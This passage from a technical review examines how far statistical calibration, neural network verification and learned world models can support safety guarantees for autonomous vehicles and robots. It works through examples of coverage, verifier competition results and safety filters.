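Coverage is the percentage of new cases that stay within the bound. For 99.9% coverage, the method needs at least 999 calibration images. With fewer, k exceeds N and the bound is infinite. With exactly 999, q is the largest error in the set. But the coverage applies to a single frame. At ten frames a second, the network processes 36,000 frames an hour, so 99.9% coverage allows 36 expected misses. Keeping the chance of any miss in that hour below 1%, by adding up the chances for each frame as in the previous section, would take about 3.6 million calibration images.

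A different score avoids this addition. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) describes how planners calibrate predictions of where a pedestrian will walk. The score is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any time on the path. Each recorded path then counts as one sample, and 99 paths are enough for 99% coverage of complete paths. Errors at neighbouring moments can be related, but the paths must still be exchangeable.

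### What the coverage figure averages over

The probability 1 − α is an average over all possible calibration sets as well as over new cases. A particular set may happen to contain only small errors. When q is the largest of 999 errors, the rule of three applies again, and there is a 5% chance that the real miss rate exceeds 0.3%, or about 108 misses an hour instead of 36. An engineer who wants to be 95% confident of 99.9% coverage from one particular set needs about 3,000 images, with q set to the largest error among them.

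The figure also averages over situations. Suppose 1% of the images show night scenes, and the network's error exceeds q in 10% of those and never by day. The overall miss rate is 0.1%, as promised, but someone who drives for an hour at night gets about 3,600 misses. An average like this cannot support a safety proof that needs the bound to hold at every state, and the situations with the most misses may well be the dangerous ones.

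Coverage can fail altogether under distribution shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, road visibility and social norms as possible causes for a planner that predicts other road users. The TaxiNet counts from Watson and colleagues show how badly a limit on the error rate can fail when the light changes. In bright images of an aircraft on the centre line and pointing right, the network reported the correct state 258 times and "heading straight" 3 times. From these 261 results alone, an engineer could be 95% confident that the long-run error rate is below about 3%. In dark images the counts were 84 and 188, so 69% of the answers were wrong. Testing more bright images would have made the engineer more confident in the limit without making it more accurate for dark images.

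Researchers have extended conformal prediction to cope with distribution shift. According to Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, some of these extensions need continual recalibration or additional estimators, while others give guarantees that are overly cautious or hold only on average over time.

### When the controller changes the data

A vehicle can itself cause distribution shift. Suppose a team records how pedestrians behave in front of a slow car and calibrates a safety margin from the recordings. The margin is small, so the team lets the car drive faster. Pedestrians react differently to a faster car, so the recordings no longer describe them. New recordings with the faster car would give a new margin, which would change the car's driving again. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) calls this endogenous distribution shift and gives conditions under which repeated calibration converges.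 In simulations with two and three agents, its method improved success rates by up to 9.6% over other conformal methods.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues want the car to be safe in every round, including those before the process settles. They assume that a pedestrian's path changes by at most β times the largest change in the car's commands, and they add that maximum change to the margin before each update. If β is 0.5 metres per m/s² and the new plan raises the car's acceleration by up to 1 m/s², the margin grows by half a metre.

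This repair replaces exchangeability between rounds with two other premises. The assumed limit on how strongly pedestrians react must be correct, and the margin in the first round must already be safe. The paper suggests that a large enough first margin will usually satisfy the second premise. The limit on reactions is harder to justify, since a small change in a car's speed can determine whether a person steps into the road or waits.

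The same problem affects perception even on an empty road. If engineers calibrate a camera network on drives that stay near the middle of the lane, a new controller that cuts corners will take the camera to positions that were rare in the calibration data. Adding a safety margin also changes the controller, and therefore the images the network receives.

### Calibrated forecasts for an obstacle that doesn't react

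If the obstacle ignores the robot, the circular dependence disappears, and engineers can calibrate the forecast of the obstacle's movement once and use it with any controller. Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) use this in *Certify, Then Select* for robots that run diffusion policies, which are networks that generate short sequences of actions from random noise. Their method draws several sequences from the policy, usually eight, discards those that fail a barrier condition, and executes the remaining one that a learned critic ranks highest. If no sequence passes, a fallback takes over. The barrier condition includes one margin for errors in forecasting the obstacle's movement and another for errors in predicting the robot's.

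They calibrate the forecast margin on whole episodes, and prove that

P(violation during an episode) ≤ ε + P(B).

Here ε is the chosen miss rate of the forecast, and B is the event that, at some moment, the robot's real position differs from its predicted position by more than the clearance left after the forecast margin. Moroncelli and Roveda state that P(B) is "not calibrated". They measured it in simulations of a robot arm carrying a can past a slowly moving obstacle, with 200 episodes for each setting.

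| Calibration of the forecast margin | Episodes in which the forecast left its margin | Episodes with event B | Collisions | Task completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% per step | 56.5% | 5.5% | 0 | 70% |
| 80% per episode | 16.5% | 9.0% | 0 | 67% |
| 95% per episode | 4.5% | 12.0% | 0 | 64% |

When margins covered 99% of individual steps, the forecast still fell outside its margin at least once in more than half of the episodes. Calibrating for 95% of whole episodes required margins only about 30% larger and reduced the success rate by 6 percentage points. This is good evidence for calibrating over the same period that the guarantee covers.

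The bound on violations in the last row is still about 17%, and most of it comes from the robot's own prediction error. Event B occurred in 24 of the 200 episodes, which is compatible at 95% confidence with a true rate of up to about 17%, so the bound could be as high as 22%. There were no collisions in the 200 episodes, so the rule of three gives a limit of 1.5% on the collision rate, a much stronger result than the theorem gives for this one controller and task. However, the calibrated ε carries over to any other controller facing the same kind of obstacle, whereas collisions would have to be counted again for each new controller.

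In another simulated task, the margin for the robot's own prediction error was set to the 95th percentile of the measured errors. The theorem about certified sequences requires that the error never exceed this margin, so its premise was probably false for about one prediction in twenty. Yet no violations occurred in the 554 episodes in which the robot executed only certified sequences. This result is encouraging, but the test only bounds the violation rate at about 0.5%, and the theorem does not explain the result.

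### Confidence that a new environment fits the old model

The calibration methods above assume that the new environment resembles the old one, or that engineers know how far it can differ. Peper and colleagues instead collect data in the new environment and calculate how plausible it is that their old model still applies. The result is the 1 − γ in the opening section's nested guarantee, which is the confidence that the old safety bound carries over to the new environment.

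To compute 1 − γ, they divide the system's possible states into tiles. In each tile, they first treat every possible distribution of estimation errors as equally likely, then update these beliefs with the errors they observe in the new environment. They draw random distributions from the updated beliefs, and the share that falls inside the old model's intervals is the confidence for that tile. They report the median across tiles.

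In their main experiment, a simulated agent had to come within 2 units of a target without hitting a barrier, using noisy estimates of the target's position. They created new environments by adding a constant error to these estimates.

| | Unchanged environment, 4 datasets | Shifted environments, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Constant error added | 0 | 2.45 to 3.00 units |
| Measured success rate | 100% | 2.5% to 50.5% |
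| Lowest success rate that the old model allows | 58% | 58% |
| Median confidence that the old model applies (1 − γ) | 65% to 78% | 0% |

In the shifted environments, the old guarantee of 58% was false, and the method correctly gave it no support. But these were easy cases, because the added error was larger than the target's radius. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments lay outside the model. The experiment therefore does not show how well the method detects a gradual change, such as dirt building up on a lens.

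In the unchanged environment, the guarantee was much weaker than the agent's performance. Multiplying the highest confidence, 78%, by 58% gives a guaranteed success rate of only 45% for an agent that never failed in the test. Even this figure is generous, because the 78% is a median across tiles, while the theorem is for the most conservative method, which would use the lowest confidence of any tile. The researchers chose the median because tiles with little data have very low confidence and would otherwise dominate the result. The median distinguishes the two kinds of environment well, but it is not the probability that the theorem requires.

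The choice of tiles can matter more than the agent's behaviour. In a small comparison, Peper and colleagues reduced the tile width from 1 unit to 0.5. The guaranteed probability of safety rose from 3.6% to 99.98%, while the median confidence that the environment fits the model fell from 46% to 41%. Narrower intervals also raised the guaranteed safety and lowered that confidence.

They also tested a vision-based system, a simulated car that must build up speed to climb a hill, with a network that estimates its position from noisy images. The model checker guaranteed success with probability 99.91% from two starting states, both already on the final slope at or near full speed. Although the state consisted of only a position and a speed, the researchers had to place the car in each of 1,008 tiles and collect 100 images per tile to build the model. They list the need for data in every tile and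 the size of the resulting models as limitations. The validation step also needs recorded runs from the new environment, so it can't support extending a service to winter roads until someone has driven on them.

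## Why not verify the learned component itself?

Testing checks a network on a sample of inputs. But a trained network is a fixed mathematical function built from additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear operations, so a computer can in principle prove how it behaves on infinitely many inputs. Programs called neural network verifiers do this. For the braking car, such a proof could replace the assumption that the network never overestimates the distance by more than 3 metres. However, the verifier requires a mathematical statement of correct behaviour, and nobody has one for camera images.

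### How a verifier works

*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) defines verification of a neural network f using two sets. X contains the inputs the network may receive, and P contains the outputs it must never produce. The verifier has to show that f(x) lies outside P for every x in X. It may succeed, find a counterexample (an input in X whose output is in P), or run out of time.

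Many of these networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input and two such units,

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1),

and suppose that y must not exceed 1.5 when x is between 0 and 2. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, works out a range for each unit in turn. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 2 and ReLU(x − 1) between 0 and 1, so y lies between −1 and 2. That is true but too loose to prove the requirement. It allows for ReLU(x) at its highest together with ReLU(x − 1) at its lowest, and no single x produces both.

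Branch and bound splits the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough. For x up to 1, ReLU(x − 1) is zero and y equals x, which is at most 1. For larger x, y = x − (x − 1) = 1, so the requirement holds. To get this exact answer, the verifier has to carry formulas in x through the network instead of plain ranges, which is called linear bound propagation.

A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, more than 10⁹⁰, so a verifier needs good bounds to rule out most of them in large groups. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best tools combine linear bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors.

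### Five numbers instead of an image

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and researchers have long used an experimental version with 45 small networks to test verifiers. Each network has five inputs: the distance to another aircraft, its direction, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The network scores five possible outputs, "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the system gives the advice with the lowest score. Because every input is a physical quantity, engineers can write requirements as ranges of numbers. For example, the advice must not be "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close ahead and flying towards this one.

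The standard benchmark checks four requirements on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original verification times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 queries with a limit of about two minutes per query. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to the other 47. Counterexamples are useful too, because engineers can run the network on them and examine the bad advice.

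Even here, the ten requirements do not define the right advice in every situation, and each covers a single piece of advice rather than a whole encounter. The proofs also take the five numbers as given, so a guarantee for the aircraft would still assume that its sensors measure them accurately.

### Checking a learned barrier function

The specification for a network that serves as a barrier function is the barrier condition, but training penalises violations only at sampled states. Wang, Cohen and colleagues state in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) that a learned safety certificate carries no guarantee by itself because of approximation errors. In one experiment, they trained the same kind of certificate several times for a simulated racing car. The car collided in 6% of trials with one of the resulting networks and in none with the others.

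Engineers can check the condition after training. One worst-case method tests it at many points and uses a Lipschitz constant to cover the space between them. Suppose the condition holds with a margin of 0.1 at some state, and the margin changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, where distance is the largest change in any one variable. The condition then holds at every state within 0.05 of that one. If each variable runs from 0 to 1, full coverage takes at least 10 points per variable, or 100 points for two variables, a million for six and 10 trillion for thirteen.

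A neural network verifier can do the same job without a grid. The competition included 12 learned barrier functions for systems with two to six state variables. The benchmark's designers had built the equations of motion and the controller into each network so that a verifier could check the conditions over the whole bounded state space. Three tools settled all 12 queries, finding that six functions met the conditions and six did not. This failure rate is not typical, because the set includes networks from both before and after fine-tuning.

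These proofs need correct equations of motion. A related benchmark on quadrotor stability replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small network trained to imitate them, which leaves only ReLU units to analyse. Two tools settled all 80 queries. The answers apply to a real quadrotor only if the network imitates the equations accurately, so the benchmark verifies one learned component by relying on another.

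The statistical alternative is to simulate the system from N random starting states that the certificate labels safe, and count the k runs that end badly. If

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β,

then engineers can be confident at level 1 − β that at most a share ε of those states lead to failure. Here C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. With k = 0, the left side is (1 − ε)ᴺ, the expression behind the rule of three. For the racing car, Wang and colleagues simulated a million starts for 2 seconds each, with ε = 1% and β = 10⁻¹⁰. The confidence is overwhelming, but the claim itself is modest, since roughly 9,400 of the million runs could fail without invalidating it.

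Wang and colleagues note that such results may not cover the worst case and may stop holding under distribution shift. Worst-case checks need known dynamics or other regularity conditions, and they can scale poorly. The paper concludes that verification lags significantly behind the methods for producing certificates.

A function derived by hand can be less safe than a learned one. In a simpler driving experiment by the same team, one classical barrier function kept the car safe in only 68% of trials, compared with averages of at least 99% for the learned ones. Wang and colleagues explain that the classical function accounts only for the track boundary, although the safety requirement also limited the car's speed and turning rate.

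### A substitute for "this image contains a pedestrian"

To verify a pedestrian detector in the same way, an engineer would need X to be the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. There is no established way to describe such sets of real images mathematically, as ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues note, so some researchers use camera surrogates. More often, researchers verify local robustness instead, which doesn't require a description of pedestrians.

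A network is locally robust at an image x₀ if it gives the same label to every image within a distance ε of x₀. The distance is often the largest change in any single colour value. With ε = 2/255, each colour value may move up or down by up to 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The permitted images form a box with a lower and an upper limit for each value, which a verifier can process.

For the braking car, a verifier might prove that the distance estimate changes by at most half a metre within such a box. If the estimate for x₀ is no more than 2.5 metres too high, the 3-metre premise holds for the whole box. But someone has to know the true distance for x₀, and the next photograph has to fall inside a box the verifier has checked.

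Local robustness does not require the original label to be right. A network that labels every image "empty road" is perfectly robust and misses every pedestrian. Researchers therefore use test images with known labels and count only those that the network classifies correctly. Ladner and colleagues give such figures for networks trained to be robust on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object:

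| Largest permitted change per colour value | Correct | Correct and provably robust |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

Each proof behind the last column covers the worst case, but only for one photograph and images very close to it. The percentage is a test result, so it applies only to photographs like those in the test.

Ordinary changes also move an image outside the box. The MetaRoom benchmark permits only tiny camera movements, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. The braking car moves 2 metres between photographs, which is 200,000 times as far. The best tools proved 93 of the benchmark's 100 queries and found counterexamples to six, although the boxes also contain images that no permitted movement would produce.

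### Randomised smoothing

Verifiers have to analyse every layer of a network. Randomised smoothing avoids this by running the network many times on copies of the image, each with random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. The method returns the label that the network gives most often, or no answer if the labels vary too much (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020, *Breaking certified defenses*).

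Suppose the network gives the winning label to a share p of all possible noisy copies. A theorem then guarantees that the most common label stays the same for every image within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the original. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, and p must be above one half. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1.

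The program estimates p from a sample because it cannot calculate it exactly, so the certificate is probabilistic. If 1,000 copies all get the label "pedestrian", the rule of three implies with 95% confidence that p is at least 99.7%. Φ⁻¹(0.997) is 2.75, so with σ = 0.5 the certified radius is about 1.37. At ten images a second, this would take 10,000 network runs per second. A 5% error allowance per image would also permit up to 1,800 unsupported certificates an hour on average, so a practical system would need a much stricter confidence level.

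A radius of 1.37 allows very little change when the change is spread across a whole image. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Darkening all of them by one step out of 255 moves the image by √150,528 / 255 = 1.52, which is outside the certified radius. The network may well still give the right label, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

### True certificates on wrong labels

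Ghiasi and colleagues altered photographs with smooth shifts in brightness that people hardly notice but that are large by the certificate's measure. They chose the shifts so that the network gave a wrong label and kept giving it when they added noise. In one example, the network labeled an altered photograph of a black swan "hook", with a large certified radius. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii on average than the originals at all four noise levels, but on the larger ImageNet photographs this was true at only one of three.

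The certificates were correct, since all images near the altered one got the same label. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the general point that certificates cannot by themselves distinguish clean inputs from manipulated ones. A better verifier would not help, because the certified statement does not cover whether the label is right. The same problem can occur without an attacker. If fog makes a pedestrian look like a post, the network may label the image "post" with a large certified radius.

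### Rounding errors

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found a different problem, in which the certified statement itself was false. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact, but computers round. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0. Jia and Rinard searched for inputs where such errors matter and found violations of robustness claims that a verifier had supposedly proved. They also constructed networks that made another kind of verifier give wrong results.

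Their violations started from artificial images, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports violations within the certified radius of unaltered test images. It mentions a possible remedy, interval arithmetic, which keeps an upper and a lower limit for every rounded result.

Developers have since dealt with part of the problem. PyRAT came third in the 2026 competition, and its developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers now check every counterexample in one fixed software environment, against the original input limits and with no tolerance. If the output violates the requirement only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, they accept the answer but do not use it to overrule another tool's proof. They call this a compromise because borderline cases can still depend on how the computer rounds.

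Another benchmark contains counterexamples that its designers made hard to find, to expose tools that wrongly report a proof. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 59 of the benchmark's 60 queries and received a penalty on the remaining one.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network, but a reported proof is harder to check. Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs others can check is a longer-term goal. Until then, users have to trust the verifier. Vibecheck, the runner-up, was built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it settled 3,108 of the 3,373 queries in the main track without a penalty. That is a strong record, but an independent checker would give more assurance about each of its 1,947 reported proofs.

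### Scale or specification?

α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 queries in the main track, or 94%. Its results on individual benchmarks show what verifiers can now handle.

| Benchmark | Inputs to the network | Requirement | Settled | Of these, proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 numbers | Rules for the advice | 186 of 186 | 139 |
| Learned barrier functions | 2 to 6 numbers | Barrier conditions at every state | 12 of 12 | 6 |
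| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 pixel values | Same label after pixel changes | 18 of 18 | 18 |
| Small YOLO object detector | 52 × 52 colour image | Still finds the same object | 66 of 72 | 66 |
| Two small vision transformers | 32 × 32 colour image | Same label after pixel changes | 123 of 200 | 123 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | Images of 30 × 30 to 64 × 64 pixels | Same label after pixel changes | 36 of 45 | 0 |

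The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 has 138 million, about 2,000 times as many as either transformer, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change. The transformer benchmark also excludes easy queries. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. But the benchmark leaves out most images with counterexamples too, so it would be unlikely to expose a false proof, and ACT received ten penalties elsewhere.

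Scale is still an obstacle to verifying perception networks. The object detector in the competition is a modified YOLOv2 with a much smaller backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. No tool proved any of the traffic sign queries.

But verifiers are scaling better. In 2024, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues found that some queries about the generated-runway system were difficult for the best verifiers. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 queries in a benchmark based on that work. However, the generator in those queries models a real runway camera no more accurately than before.

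Specification is therefore the harder obstacle for perception. A verifier with unlimited computing power could settle every ACAS Xu query and prove or disprove robustness around any photograph, but it could not determine whether the photograph shows a pedestrian. A formula that decided this for every array of pixels would itself be a perfect pedestrian detector, leaving engineers little reason to train a network. Faster verifiers could handle larger perception networks and more detailed camera surrogates, but they could not prove that a surrogate conforms to the real camera.

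## What happens when the model of the world is learned?

The generated runway replaced the camera, but the aircraft's motion still followed equations that engineers had written down. For many tasks, nobody has such equations. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm that must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling them. Anyone can recognise a spill in a photograph, but it is very hard to write down which movements will cause one. They therefore train a world model on recorded images and actions and run the safety check inside it.

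### A safety filter inside a learned model

An encoder network compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z (544 numbers in one of their experiments). A transition network predicts the latent state z′ that follows from an action a. A classifier ℓ(z) returns a negative number if z looks like a failure. A safety value V combines the three:

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′) }.

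V(z) is the lowest value of ℓ that the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on. If V(z) is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. The filter computes V for the state that a proposed action would lead to. If the value is too low, the filter replaces the action with one from a safety policy.

Suppose ℓ is 1 for a bag at rest, 0.5 for a bag that the arm has just yanked up, and −1 for a spill. If every action after a yank ends in a spill, V(yanked) = min{0.5, −1} = −1, and the filter blocks the yank before anything has spilled. But if the transition network wrongly predicts that the arm can still bring the bag safely to rest, V(yanked) is 0.5, and the filter allows the yank.

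| Learned part | Task | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Compresses the images | Leaves out that the bag is open |
| Transition model | Predicts the result of an action | Predicts that a yanked bag can be saved |
| Failure classifier | Recognises failures | Overlooks a small spill |
| Value function | Summarises all possible futures | Is too high in rarely visited states |
| Safety policy | Supplies the replacement action | Tilts the bag further |

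The filter's verdict depends on the encoder, transition model, classifier and value function. Once it intervenes, the outcome also depends on the safety policy.

The equation for V comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method that gives proofs when the dynamics and the failures are known. Here, both are learned, and V is only an approximation found by trial and error inside the model. Nakamura and colleagues state that even an exact V would assure only that the robot tries its hardest to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". In their tests, the filter still reduced safety violations by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy trained by imitation.

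### What the encoder leaves out

A filter can fail even if its transition model is perfect. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, construct a system with two state variables, x₁ and x₂, and an encoder that keeps only x₁. In a simple version, the system is safe while h = 1 − x₁ − x₂ is at least zero, and x₂ grows in proportion to its own size. If x₁ stays at 0 and x₂ starts at 0, h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01, h = 1 − 0.01eᵗ, which becomes negative after about 4.6 seconds. In both cases, the model correctly predicts that the latent state stays at 0. No monitor that receives only latent states and actions can distinguish the two cases.

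If the discarded part of the state stays bounded, a latent certificate can still be worth something. The paper proves that

h ≥ −(Lγ/α + D),

where γ is the largest error of the latent model, L is the greatest steepness of the latent barrier function and α is the rate in the barrier condition. D is the most by which safety can vary among real states that share a latent state. An engineer can build both margins into the barrier. But calculating γ and D requires the true state, which a robot with a camera does not have.

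This can happen with trained encoders too. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, simulated a ball rolling through a maze in which a block appeared at a random place. The block was visible in the images, but the world model's encoder left it out of the latent state. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that an action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter classified both scenes the same way in every pair.

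Conformal calibration set the filter's threshold so that it should accept at most 2% of hazardous actions. It accepted 1.8%, which agrees with the theorem. But it accepted 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. The overall rate hid this because it included many wall hazards that the filter caught. A separate encoder, trained only on safety labels, reduced the acceptance rate for block hazards to 2.9%.

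### Filters that adapt to wrong predictions

A world model can also be wrong about things that its encoder does keep. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) uses the robot's observations to detect this. At each step, its filter measures the prediction error, which is the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. The filter computes a radius from recent errors. This radius grows after an error exceeds it and otherwise tends to shrink. The filter then searches all latent states within that radius of the next prediction for the lowest safety value, and uses this value to decide whether to block the action.

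In their first simulation, a car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The adaptive filter steered it away from an obstacle, but with three earlier filters it crashed. One of these was UNISafe, from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), which becomes cautious when the predictions of several networks differ. Here the predictions were similar but all wrong. Another filter, ACoFi, compares the value function with a target computed from the same world model, so the two can match even when both are wrong.

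In the second simulation, a robot arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. With ordinary prediction errors, the adaptive filter had the fewest failures. When Cao and Bansal delayed the images or changed the model's time step, the arm completed the task most often with the adaptive filter. UNISafe had fewer failures under these changes, but it often stopped the arm from finishing.

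They also ran 480 hardware trials in which an arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The arm replayed recorded movements, 20 failed and 20 successful ones for each of three conditions. Under ordinary conditions, every filter prevented many of the failures. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, only the adaptive filter and UNISafe still prevented most of them. When the images arrived ten frames late, the best of the older filters prevented half as many failures as the adaptive one. With 20 failed movements per condition, even a filter that prevented every failure could have a true miss rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

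Cao and Bansal write that their method is reactive and "does not provide formal safety guarantees". They do prove a theorem, but it bounds only how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With the hardware settings, it states with 75% probability that this happens in at most a share

0.45 + 17/T

of T steps. For a ten-second run at 15 steps a second, that is 56% of the steps. The theorem also assumes that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs, which can be false once the filter starts to intervene. Nor does it establish that V is right anywhere inside the radius. And because the method compares latent states, it cannot detect a hazard that the encoder has dropped.

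### How a prediction error reaches an action

*Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey that draws on 163 works, traces errors through six stages: observations, state and memory, prediction, planning, action and feedback. In its example, a robot approaches an obstacle hidden from view.

1. The robot's internal state loses the obstacle's position.
2. The world model therefore predicts a clear path.
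3. The estimated risk of driving on falls, and this plan now ranks above braking.
4. The robot drives on, and a delay in carrying out commands leaves too little time to stop.
5. What the robot records may then distort its later state estimates or its training.

Many prediction errors don't affect the decision. The survey calls an error decision-critical if it changes a safety-relevant part of the decision, such as which plans count as feasible or which one ranks as safest. Misplacing a building behind a car by 20 metres probably won't change the chosen action, but misplacing a pedestrian at the kerb by half a metre can. An average over all predictions weights both errors by size, regardless of their consequences. The survey also notes that few studies follow the whole chain from prediction to harm, and that a collision alone does not show where the failure began.

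Accurate prediction is also not enough to assure safety, according to Zou (2026) in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without including the limits within which engineers validated the car.

### Why a search finds the model's mistakes

The 2% bound in the maze applied to random actions. The researchers left for future work the task of extending it to actions that a planner proposes. This gap matters because a planner compares many plans and chooses one that scores highly under the model. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the model is wrong about it.

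Suppose a check wrongly passes 1% of unsafe plans, independently of each other. If a planner tries n unsafe plans, at least one passes with probability

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This is 63% for 100 plans and 99% for 500.

The planner's final choice can be unsafe far more than 1% of the time, depending on how it chooses among the plans that pass the check. Suppose it has 500 safe plans, which all pass, and 500 unsafe ones, of which about five pass. If it picks at random from the plans that passed, its choice is unsafe about 1% of the time. But if it picks the fastest plan, and the unsafe plans are faster because they skip precautions, it chooses an unsafe plan in about 99% of searches, even though the check is as accurate as before. The check's average accuracy therefore puts no useful limit on how often the chosen plan is unsafe.

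The 63% and 99% figures hold only if the check's errors are independent. If a single flaw makes the check pass either all the unsafe plans in a situation or none of them, the chance that one passes stays at 1% however many the planner tries. But most planners move towards plans with better predictions, so they may find the model's errors sooner than random sampling would.

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured the effect with published world models. Its main planner, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the best predicted outcomes, samples new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. After each round, the researchers executed the current plan in a simulator. One task, Wall, was to get through a door between two rooms.

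| Rounds of search | Plans that reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 11 | 56% |
| 30 | 39% |
| 60 | 28% |

The model's predicted cost kept falling while the plans got worse. After 30 rounds, the final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted cost distinguished these failures from successes no better than chance.

The effect varied widely. In seven of 13 combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems the search had solved at some point, but in the other six it failed on at most 8%. On Wall, the search exploited position labels in the training data that did not match the images. Tian and colleagues raised the success rate there to 76% by adding another learned component, a network that infers the actions from the predicted states and penalises plans whose actions don't match.

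*Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns and found that every planner overestimated its returns by a similar amount. It found no evidence that its more powerful search method, which combines gradient-based search with sampling, exploited errors in the learned model more than sampling alone did. The paper attributes the overestimates to how it trained its estimate of future returns.

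*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks some policy above another when the true ranking is the reverse. The paper proves that, over a large enough set of policies, essentially every model that does not reproduce the true ranking is exploitable, except models that rate all policies the same. The theorem shows that a wrongly ranked pair exists, but not that a planner will find it or that the mistake will be serious. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which the model is safe from exploitation if small reversals don't count.

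One remedy is to retrain the model on the plans the search produces, as *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) proposes. Two papers from 2026 calculate whether a model is good enough for a particular decision.

### Comparing the error with the advantage

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, compare a new plan π₁ with a reference plan π₀, such as the robot's usual behaviour. Let J be a plan's true expected return and Ĵ the return that the model predicts. They prove that

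J(π₁) − J(π₀) ≥ Ĵ(π₁) − Ĵ(π₀) − ε(π₁) − ε(π₀),

where ε(π) adds up the model's errors over the steps of plan π. The new plan is certainly better if its predicted advantage exceeds the two error terms together.

Suppose the return is 1 for a safe drive and 0 for a crash, so that J is the probability of a safe drive. The model predicts 99.2% for the new plan and 99.0% for the old one, and each prediction may be off by 0.15 percentage points. The predicted improvement is 0.2 points, but the two errors could total 0.3, so the guaranteed improvement is −0.1 points and the new plan might be worse. If the predictions were 95% and 90%, the new plan would be at least 3 points better even with errors of one point each. A less accurate model can therefore justify a decision that a more accurate one cannot. Zhu and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small errors can reverse the ranking of two actions,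 and that a model can be as wrong as possible about what happens next and still assign every plan the correct value.

The inequality is proved, but applying it requires a value for ε, which averages the model's errors over the states that each plan would visit in the real world. Nobody has data on those states for an untried plan. Zhu and colleagues offer two ways to bound the error.

Conformal calibration learns an error bound from earlier comparisons whose true outcomes are known. The probability that the method accepts a plan and the plan brings no improvement is then at most α + δ, where α is the miss rate of the error bound and δ is that of the estimated advantage. This requires new comparisons to be exchangeable with the old ones, which may be false if a stronger search produced the new ones. Also, α + δ limits the share of all comparisons, not of accepted plans, so if it is 1% and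 the method accepts 2% of plans, up to half of the accepted plans could bring no improvement.

Alternatively, engineers can try every action in every state n times, and a theorem then bounds the model's error for all state–action pairs at once. Since the bound covers every plan, it holds however the planner searches. But this method requires known rewards and a finite list of states, which doesn't exist for camera images. It also takes many trials. For 16 states, four actions and a 95% confidence level, bounding the sampling error in each pair's transition probabilities by one percentage point takes about 98,000 trials per pair, or 6.3 million in total.

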